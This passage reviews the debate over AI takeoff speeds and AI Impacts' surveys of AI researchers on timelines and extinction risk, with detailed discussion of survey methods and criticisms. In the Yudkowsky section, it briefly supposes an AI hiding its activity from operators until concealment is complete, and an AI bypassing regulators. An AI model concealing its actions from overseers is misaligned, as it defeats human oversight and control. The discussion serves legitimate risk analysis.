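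The work of AI Impacts and Christiano's essay support each other. AI Impacts had collected cases in which technology did or didn't jump, and Christiano gave a reason why jumps should be rare when many people are trying to improve something. He referred his readers to AI Impacts, which gave nearly the same reply as he did to the argument from evolution. Other people treated the two as a joint case, as in a question on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, titled *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* One LessWrong reader became more inclined to expect continuous progress after reading the essay, mainly because of its point about chimpanzees. Another, who already knew Christiano's view, became less inclined to share it because they had expected a better defence.

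Daniel Kokotajlo then used Christiano's definition in an AI Impacts page on economic history, looking for periods in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 come close, since output doubled then but had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. However, output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300. Kokotajlo therefore treated the period as a brief acceleration, and perhaps a different kind of case from the ones that mattered.

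### Jumps and fast continuous growth

In a 2020 review of the arguments, Sammy Martin distinguished sudden progress from fast progress, which people in this debate were often treating as the same thing. He called progress discontinuous if AI's capability, or the rate at which it improves, jumps suddenly, and fast but continuous if a single pattern of growth gets steeper. He thought both sides agreed that progress would be very rapid once AI matched people at everything, including AI research, but disagreed about whether it would speed up steadily before then or stay slow until some threshold.

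The argument from an intelligence explosion supports a jump only if there is a level of ability below which self-improvement stalls and above which each improvement leads to more. An AI better than every human researcher could improve itself quickly, but a slightly worse AI should be able to do so almost as quickly. Martin found no convincing reason to expect such a threshold, though he thought the question depended on how AGI would work, which nobody knew. He suggested listing the abilities that AI still lacked, such as cumulative learning, and asking how useful a system would be if it had all but one of them.

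He also gave two explanations for past jumps. In some cases, such as early aircraft, few people were working on the problem, so a small team could make several advances in a row. In others, such as nuclear weapons, the technology could not work at all until every part was in place. The first explanation is unlikely to apply to something as valuable as AGI, which leaves the second.

The distinction matters for safety research because some proposals for controlling advanced AI use a weaker system to supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. That could work even if progress is very fast, as long as each step is small, but a large jump would leave the supervisor too far behind. However, continuous progress doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, so AI Impacts was right to hedge its claim that such an advantage requires a jump. Martin quoted a scenario in which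 a leading project is only six months ahead of its rivals, but innovation is so rapid that this lead equals 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without a jump but is still dangerously steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all, and less than another year to far surpass people. AI Impacts had said in 2018 that quantitative models like this could make a strong case for an intelligence explosion. Davidson's model strengthens the case for fast progress but doesn't include a jump.

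### Yudkowsky's objection to reasoning from past technologies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected this style of reasoning because he didn't think the lengths of bridges had anything to do with how intelligence works. He and Christiano debated it in a series of written conversations in September 2021, and other researchers joined in. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger explained the worry by imagining an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without enormous hardware. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computation, so universes with and without one could have exactly the same bridges and ships. Measuring them therefore gives us almost no evidence about which kind of universe we live in.

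Yudkowsky thought human evolution was much better evidence because it concerns intelligence itself. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape into an animal that could eventually build nuclear power plants. He accepted that evolution hadn't selected for that ability, but argued that a small change in the design of a mind can still open up many new fields at once. Such a change is possible regardless of what evolution selected for, so AI researchers might come across one too.

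Yudkowsky also denied that having most of a technology gives people most of its effects. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. A year before Bitcoin, no digital currency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Because regulation keeps many useful products off the market, weaker AI might have little effect on the economy before a much stronger system bypassed the regulators. He expected that people would always be able to find some smooth trend afterwards, but doubted that this would have helped anyone predict the first powered flight.

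Finally, Yudkowsky objected to where Christiano had placed the burden of proof. Christiano had treated smooth progress as the default and then shown that each argument against it might fail. Yudkowsky replied that someone could write the same essay in reverse, with a fast takeoff as the default. AI Impacts' page is open to the same criticism, since many of its replies rely on the base rate.

Ajeya Cotra answered that the historical study estimates how often someone finds an idea that greatly improves a technology when many people are already spending heavily on improving it. That situation applies to both AI and bridges, so the two don't otherwise need to be much alike. The researcher Carl Shulman added that history shows how much progress tends to come from individual ideas. If a few enormous insights were responsible for most progress, the work of thousands of inventors, including past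 work in computer science, would not add up to such regular trends. He already expected AI to accelerate sharply as it began to improve its own hardware and software, and he considered an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment an additional unlikely event.

Christiano said that new inventions usually start out unimpressive and become important only after an industry has formed around them, when the easy large improvements have already been made. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, for example, had no effect on the travel business. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he expected that an earlier one could have done so in a month, and that people would have used it.

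The answer meets part of the objection, because bridges are some evidence of how often a competitive search leads to a leap, and that is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about minds. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on general intelligence having a threshold, and this evidence can't show whether it does, so it shouldn't make anyone very confident that AI won't jump. Yudkowsky's evidence for a jump is also limited. It is largely one evolutionary transition, for which Christiano and AI Impacts had given a plausible alternative explanation.

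Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction on which they disagreed, since each thought his view fitted ordinary events. They did closely examine DeepMind's Go programs, which Yudkowsky believed had broken the trend and should have surprised people who expected smooth progress. Christiano first estimated that the programs were about five years ahead of the trend. He then recalculated in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That amounted to 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on roughly ten.

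Ten years is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, so the case is borderline. In 2018 AI Impacts left open whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games, was a discontinuity. It said that a substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already been working to improve, would make it expect more jumps around AGI. Go comes close to fitting that description, and people do seem to have been working on it already, because programmers had made steady progress since about 1980. Christiano explained DeepMind's lead by saying that those earlier efforts had been small, sometimes a single programmer, while DeepMind had a large laboratory. This is fair, but it also shows that a well-funded group can get far ahead when others have put little into a problem.

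### The same test applied to recent AI

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes it possible to apply AI Impacts' method to more general systems. The index combines models' results on many tests into one score. The calculation here comes from neither AI Impacts nor Epoch AI. The record was 125.8 in March 2023, 130.0 in June 2024 and 136.6 in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared:

earlier rate = (130.0 − 125.8) ÷ 1.27 years = 3.3 points per year

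years ahead = (136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 0.23 = about 1.8

The September record was therefore about 1.8 years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten-year threshold. To reach that threshold, a single advance would have had to add about 34 points. The 1.8-year figure depends on the earlier rate of growth, which comes from only two scores and a period when the record rose slowly. Epoch AI found that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that earlier rate, the lead would be about 0.6 years.

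The faster growth isn't a jump in AI Impacts' sense, because its lead over the old trend builds up over many advances rather than coming from one. At 15 points a year, the record would be ten years ahead of the old 3.3-point trend in less than three years, even if no single model had jumped ahead. For someone trying to prepare, that may matter as much as a jump. AI Impacts' method avoids counting faster growth as a jump by starting a new trend once progress has clearly sped up. Martin's broader definition includes sudden changes of rate, so the acceleration of 2024 could count as a discontinuity for him if it was abrupt enough.

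One index can't settle the dispute. It averages many skills, so a sudden gain in one of them may hardly show. Equal gains in points also may not be equally useful, and the scores used here cover too few years to be a good basis for judging a jump of ten years' progress. Yudkowsky expected individual benchmarks to stay fairly close to their trends in the short run, partly because developers work to raise their scores on them. He thought his disagreement with Christiano would be easier to see in how often benchmarks in a large set jumped above their trends. Cotra suggested betting on that over two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle on the terms.

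## What have AI researchers said in its surveys since 2016?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), most recently in December 2024. The combined forecasts from that round give a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. About half of the respondents put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

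AI Impacts took well over a year to publish these results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, dates publication to September 2026, though the headline may have been on the AI Impacts site by early August. The respondents answered before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

### Who answers the survey

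AI Impacts chooses whom to invite by where they have published. In 2016 it wrote to researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. It used the same conferences in 2022. It says it divided the researchers who had published there at random between its own survey and one run by other people, then contacted everyone in its half whose email address it could find. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. In 2024 it used the same six venues.

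In 2023 AI Impacts offered each participant $50, or a donation of that amount to charity, and sent reminders to people who hadn't replied. The payment and reminders should help bring in researchers who have no strong feelings about the future of AI and would otherwise ignore the email.

| Round | Invitations | Response rate | Respondents | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Year of 50% chance of FAOL | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
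|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | Not asked |
| Mid-2022 | About 4,271 | 17% | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 20,066 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

HLMI and FAOL are two definitions of human-level AI, explained below. The extinction column gives the answers to the most general of several questions on the subject.

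The response rate for 2023 leaves out about 1,600 addresses that didn't work. In 2024, 2,052 people responded, but AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 10% response rate counts all 2,052. If mistaken invitations were equally common among people who didn't respond, the rate for the intended group would be about the same.

The response rate has fallen in every round, which leaves more room for non-response bias. Because the venues changed in 2023, the later rounds also sampled a somewhat different population from the earlier ones. But almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) match those from 2016 and 2022, so these rounds are easier to compare with one another than with a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, who changed many of the questions and the definition of HLMI.

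### Two definitions and two ways of asking

Each respondent answers only some of the questions. AI Impacts assigns versions of the questions at random, which keeps the survey short and tests how much the wording matters. If two large, randomly chosen groups give very different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is probably the cause, rather than differences between the groups.

Some participants receive a question about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others receive one about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

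Both definitions are about what is feasible, so a job counts as automatable even if every employer chooses to keep people in it. Respondents must ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury. For the HLMI question, they must also assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, so their dates don't allow for a war or a worldwide ban on AI research.

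AI Impacts also varies how it frames the question. In the fixed-probability version, respondents give the number of years until they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-year version, they give the probability that HLMI will exist by each of three dates, such as ten and twenty years ahead. The fixed-year version tends to produce later forecasts, although someone with a clear and consistent forecast could answer both versions from the same beliefs. AI Impacts combines the results because it has no strong reason to trust one version over the other.

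### From three numbers to a combined forecast

Each respondent's answers amount to three points on a graph, with years along the bottom and the probability that HLMI has arrived up the side. AI Impacts turns these into a forecast for every year in three steps:

1. For each person, it finds the smooth curve that passes closest to the three points. It uses gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero and can rise early or late, gently or steeply. Two numbers fix the shape of such a curve, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly.
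2. For each future year, it reads the height of every person's curve and takes the average. These averages form a new curve for the whole group.
3. It finds the year in which the group's curve reaches 50%.

Suppose one person's curve reaches 90% by 2047, another's 40% and a third's 20%. The average is 50%, so 2047 is the group's even-odds year, although none of them gave it even odds. The published date therefore comes from averaging probabilities. It isn't the year a typical respondent named, and it doesn't imply that respondents agree.

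AI Impacts says of the researchers' 2023 forecasts that "individuals disagreed a lot". In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging also depend on several judgement calls. Other analysts could reasonably make these differently.

### Human-level AI has moved closer

The 2016 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. By the end of 2024, that estimate had fallen to 18 years. About eight years of the reduction come from time passing, and the other 19 come from researchers predicting an earlier date.

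The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, while the 2023 comparison implies 2060.) It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024. Researchers seem to have reacted to what they had just seen, which is reasonable, but this also suggests that many of them had not expected it.

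For a planner who cares about early arrival, the 10% date is more useful than the 50% date because it shows how early some of the probability falls. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that the combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey. The 2016 respondents had given it a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025.

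*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported the 2016 results, including a large regional difference. Respondents from Asia gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Both groups published at the same conferences, so reading the same research had evidently not led them to similar forecasts.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

In 2024, respondents asked about FAOL gave it a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. Every earlier round also had a gap, of 77 years in 2016, about 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

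The respondents put full automation of labor generations later than HLMI, which is hard to make sense of because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job better and more cheaply too. Full automation of labor should then come no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, since the definition of full automation only requires that suitable machines *could be built*.

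The idea that a job involves more than a list of tasks is a poor explanation for the gap. A surgeon also has to decide what to do next, work with a team and take responsibility when something goes wrong, but deciding and coordinating are tasks too. Patients may want a human surgeon, but AI Impacts' definition instructs respondents to ignore that preference. Chance is also a poor explanation, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and the gap has recurred four times.

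According to Portfolio, Grace and her co-authors say in the 2024 results that the reason for such a large gap is unclear, and that differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues argued that, so far as the two terms refer to the same event, the difference seems to come from framing.

The order of the questions could contribute. Before respondents give a date for full automation, they consider several occupations, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and name one they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. This is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't show which answer is better. Thinking about concrete jobs might correct a careless guess, or it might make people focus on whatever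 job is hardest to imagine being automated.

Answers to the two questions give very different dates, but they shifted by a similar proportion. Between 2022 and 2024, the expected wait roughly halved for both, from about 38 years to 18 for HLMI and from 142 years to 74 for full automation. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but much weaker evidence for any particular year. Quoting only 2042 for HLMI or only 2098 for full automation hides most of the uncertainty.

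### Predictions for particular tasks

"Every task" is difficult to picture, so AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements. It counts a task as *feasible* if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system to do it within a year. Respondents therefore don't have to predict what laboratories will want to work on.

In the 2016 survey, researchers' combined forecasts were that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestseller by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053.

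The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, seven more than the year before. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments from scratch, and to produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician. They gave the same odds that AI would be able to download a large language model and train it further without help.

Only six of the 39 had an even-odds date more than ten years away:

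- replicating a high-quality machine learning paper (12 years)
- working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it (12 years)
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years)
- researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years)
- proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals (22 years)
- solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years)

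These answers make the FAOL date look even stranger, because respondents in the same round put full automation 93 years away, more than three times as far as the most distant task on the list. The two could be consistent if some jobs contain tasks much harder than wiring a house or solving a Millennium Prize problem, but nobody has shown what those tasks are. The HLMI answers have a similar but smaller problem. Respondents put the ability to do every task 24 years away, three years before the ability to solve famous open problems, even though some human workers solve such problems.

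The list also shows that the large shift between 2022 and 2023 was uneven. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the even-odds dates moved about one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Dates a few years away have less room to move than dates several decades away, which explains some of the difference. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their general view of AI more than their view of what it would soon be able to do.

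### What happens after human-level AI

AI Impacts has also asked respondents to rate how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. In the short version they read, AI systems come to do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

In 2022, 54% of the researchers who answered thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being correct.

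Respondents also estimated what would follow if HLMI existed. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. By 2022 the 50% estimate had risen to 60%, while the 80% estimate for faster progress was unchanged.

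Most respondents therefore expect human-level AI to transform technology eventually, but they think a transformation within two years is unlikely. The answers don't show whether the change would be smooth, because a tenfold acceleration over thirty years could come steadily or in a few jumps. The answers also cover only the period after HLMI. In Christiano's slow takeoff, much of the acceleration comes before HLMI, so a respondent who agreed with him might give a low probability to a further tenfold increase.

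### How bad and how good the outcome might be

The most widely quoted results concern extinction. In its general question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI Impacts asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers therefore also include futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them.

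In 2023 the median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean was higher in both rounds because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

The doubling of the median probably overstates how much more worried researchers became. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small group moving from 5% to 10% can double the median if the middle respondent is among them. The mean also rose, but only by about two percentage points.

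AI Impacts has two other versions of the question. One is about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the other is limited to the next hundred years. When AI Impacts pooled all three in 2024, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of the people who answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The 2023 answers again show how much the wording matters. The median for loss of control was 10%, twice the median for the general question. But the general question includes catastrophes caused by loss of control, so its answer should be at least as high. Mentioning a specific cause may make the danger easier to imagine. The hundred-year version had a median of 5%, the same as the version with no time limit, which is consistent if respondents think nearly all of the danger will come within a century.

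Every respondent also gets a separate question about the long-run effect of HLMI. It asks them to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and gives human extinction as an example of "extremely bad". The median for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace cites this question to answer the complaint that the extinction result comes from one question put to a fraction of the sample. Everyone who completed the survey was asked about the subject in two different ways, and in 2023 the median answer to each of the four questions was at least 5%.

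Respondents were still optimistic overall, with 68% in 2023 saying that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Attendees at a Harvard event on AI risk gave far higher estimates when researchers asked them an adapted version of the general question. Their mean was 50.5% even before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chooses to attend such an event, and also to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress since AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

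### Nearer dangers

AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% had this level of concern about dangerous groups acquiring powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality.

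Only 46% felt the same about a powerful AI whose goals people had set badly. This can fit with the extinction answers, because the answers about concern combine how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. A person can put a 10% chance on a catastrophe and still be more concerned about harms they consider almost certain.

### The pace of progress and safety research

Despite these worries, AI researchers don't agree that progress should slow down. AI Impacts asks respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change of speed affects all projects equally. That assumption removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors would catch up.

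In 2024, 34% of respondents wanted faster AI progress, 34% wanted slower progress and 29% wanted the current rate. In 2023, about 38% had wanted faster progress and 35% slower. The total share in favour of slowing down hardly changed, but the share who wanted progress to be *much* slower rose from 5% to 9%, while the share who wanted it somewhat slower fell from 30% to about 25%.

Support for safety research is much broader. AI Impacts defines this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, and asks whether society should give it more or less priority. Just under half of respondents wanted more in 2016, compared with 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the increase had happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and before the largest changes in the forecasts for HLMI. The question doesn't specify a budget or what would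 have to be cut, so giving safety research more priority is easier to support than a proposal to slow down.

AI Impacts has also asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system could be dangerous if the goals people give it leave out something they care about. In 2023, 54% of respondents said this problem was very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

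## How far can the survey results be trusted?

A median estimate of a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or something similar is alarming if it reflects what AI researchers in general believe, but less so if it mainly reflects who chose to answer or how AI Impacts worded the question. The same doubts apply to the forecast dates, a few of which can now be compared with events.

### The people who stayed away

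In January 2024, soon after AI Impacts released its 2023 results, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do work. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

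The magazine pointed out that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders who promote effective altruism and had backed campaigns about existential risk from AI. The project's past ties to MIRI could also bias the sample, since people who share MIRI's concerns might recognise the organisers and be more likely to reply.

Mitchell's reason for not answering has little to do with her views on extinction. If everyone who didn't answer were like her, the sample would be smaller, but respondents would not be much more worried than the field as a whole. Dietterich declined because of his views, and each refusal like his makes the survey overstate how worried researchers are.

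Grace replied to such criticism in October 2025, in AI Impacts' FAQ. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the questions didn't mention extinction until the third page. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end. Grace calculated that even in the worst case, where the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were all the least worried people in the sample, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%.

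That answer works well for 2023 but less well for 2022. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey that year. On the same worst-case assumption, the true 2022 median would be the answer now at about the 31st percentile. There is no sign that dropping out was related to worry about extinction, and the 2023 survey, which a larger share of respondents finished, gave the same medians. Still, the 2022 figures are weaker than a reader of the FAQ might think.

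A high completion rate is also no evidence about the people who never opened the survey, who in 2023 made up about 82% of those with working email addresses. Grace has only indirect evidence about them. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with no logo. All of them got response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders. She was mainly trying to raise the response rate, and calls this "not a careful scientific experiment". In 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

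Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given those impacts little or no thought. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it.

The published paper is unclear about how much difference such thinking makes. In one table, people who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome. In another, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave it more than 10%. If both tables describe the same people, one of them is wrong, because at least half of a group with a median of 5% must have answered 5% or less. The mistake is probably the 71%, which is hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave 10% or more. On the separate extinction questions, people who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%.

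Comparing these groups addresses the concern that people worried about AI were too keen to respond, but not the concern that sceptics stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace thought this kind of refusal might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she doubted it.

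In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If all the sceptics who refused would have answered less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, sceptics would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to pull the median below 5%. The median would therefore stay at 5% or above with Grace's 10%, but fall just below it with two in twelve. Even then, nearly half of all researchers would give a 5% chance or more.

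Surveys by other teams have also found serious worry about AI, though AI Impacts' figure of 5% for an extremely bad outcome may be somewhat high. Grace and colleagues report that about 20% of those invited took part in the 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, and that the median probability respondents gave for such an outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

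### Who is missing from the sample

Senior researchers were less likely to reply to the 2023 survey, as Mitchell suspected. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited people in general. But this makes little difference to the worry about extinction, because 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for twenty years or more.

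The largest gap was in industry, whose workers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, so the shortage probably doesn't distort that figure much. It could matter more for the predicted dates, since staff at the leading AI companies see systems months before anybody else.

AI Impacts finds people to survey through their publications, so it can't invite researchers whose employers keep their work secret. The 2024 round therefore probably included few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, expect the problem to grow as companies take over more of AI research. In their own survey, more than 75% of respondents worked in universities.

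### What people mean by 5%

The 2022 results became famous partly through a misquotation. In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from people's inability to control AI. The figure came from AI Impacts' question about loss of control, which had a median answer of 10%. Only 162 people answered it, fewer than 4% of those invited, so the talk's "half of AI researchers" was half of those 162 respondents. The talk also left out that the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction.

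AI Impacts assigned the question at random, so the 162 answers are a fair sample of the people who took the survey, and the figure of "half" has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. So Harris and Raskin had the number about right, but they were wrong about whose opinion it was and what it was about.

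Grace thinks one of the survey's real weaknesses is that it combined extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts combined them because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's story, whether or not everyone died. But nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is small, because some respondents wrote in other catastrophes when given the chance.

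Karger and colleagues (2023) asked only about extinction. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert in that study gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, was 0.38%.

In the same study, Karger and colleagues asked two groups of college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. One group gave a probability. The other first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers react the same way, an answer of 5% might mean little more than "unlikely".

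Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, should enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and she finds it hard to believe that those answers also represent tiny fractions. People who have thought more about the subject have presumably come across other small probabilities, yet they give slightly higher figures. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and that the lower answers may not be better.

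That last reply is fair, because a list of very rare events may lead people to give tiny numbers, just as a percentage box may lead them to give whole ones. These are only arguments, but AI Impacts could test them by asking a few hundred of its respondents for "1 in X".

Dietterich also objected that the wording of some questions requires respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question about its long-run effects does require this, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't, and their medians are at least as high. Van Erven's complaint that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction is harder to answer. Respondents have to imagine the mechanism, so two people who both write 5% may have quite different events in mind.

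Answers also vary widely around the median. The commentator Richard Hanania quotes figures from a December 2024 survey, apparently AI Impacts' own, in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and about as many put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since even 1% would be an extraordinary risk for an industry to run, but the spread is a good reason not to treat the median as a consensus.

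### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They chose this question to avoid asking for probabilities. They read and sorted 3,718 answers, and only 3.4% were about existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

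The two surveys measured different things, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts' results. AI Impacts' respondents were more concerned about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. If every researcher ranked the dangers that way, AI Impacts could still report a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues might find nobody who named extinction first.

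The 3.4% also looks smaller than it is, because O'Donovan and colleagues sorted answers into about fifty categories and no worry got much above 10%. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The four add up to 10.4%, about as much as malicious use, but this is an upper limit because one answer could go into as many as three categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for a framing that excludes other ideas of risk. The first criticism is partly fair, but the second doesn't account for AI Impacts' questions about nearer dangers, which half the respondents saw before any about extinction.

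Their own sample is more open to self-selection. They invited 99,516 people, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. Their published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for 2023 also includes anyone who answered a question, but 14% of those invited reached the last one.

### How the dates depend on the method

Wording affects the dates even more than it affects the risk estimates. In 2023, people who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The raw answers, which Tom Adamczewski sets out in his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, show the same effect without any curve-fitting. The median respondent asked for the date of a 50% chance said 20 years, but the median respondent asked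 for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

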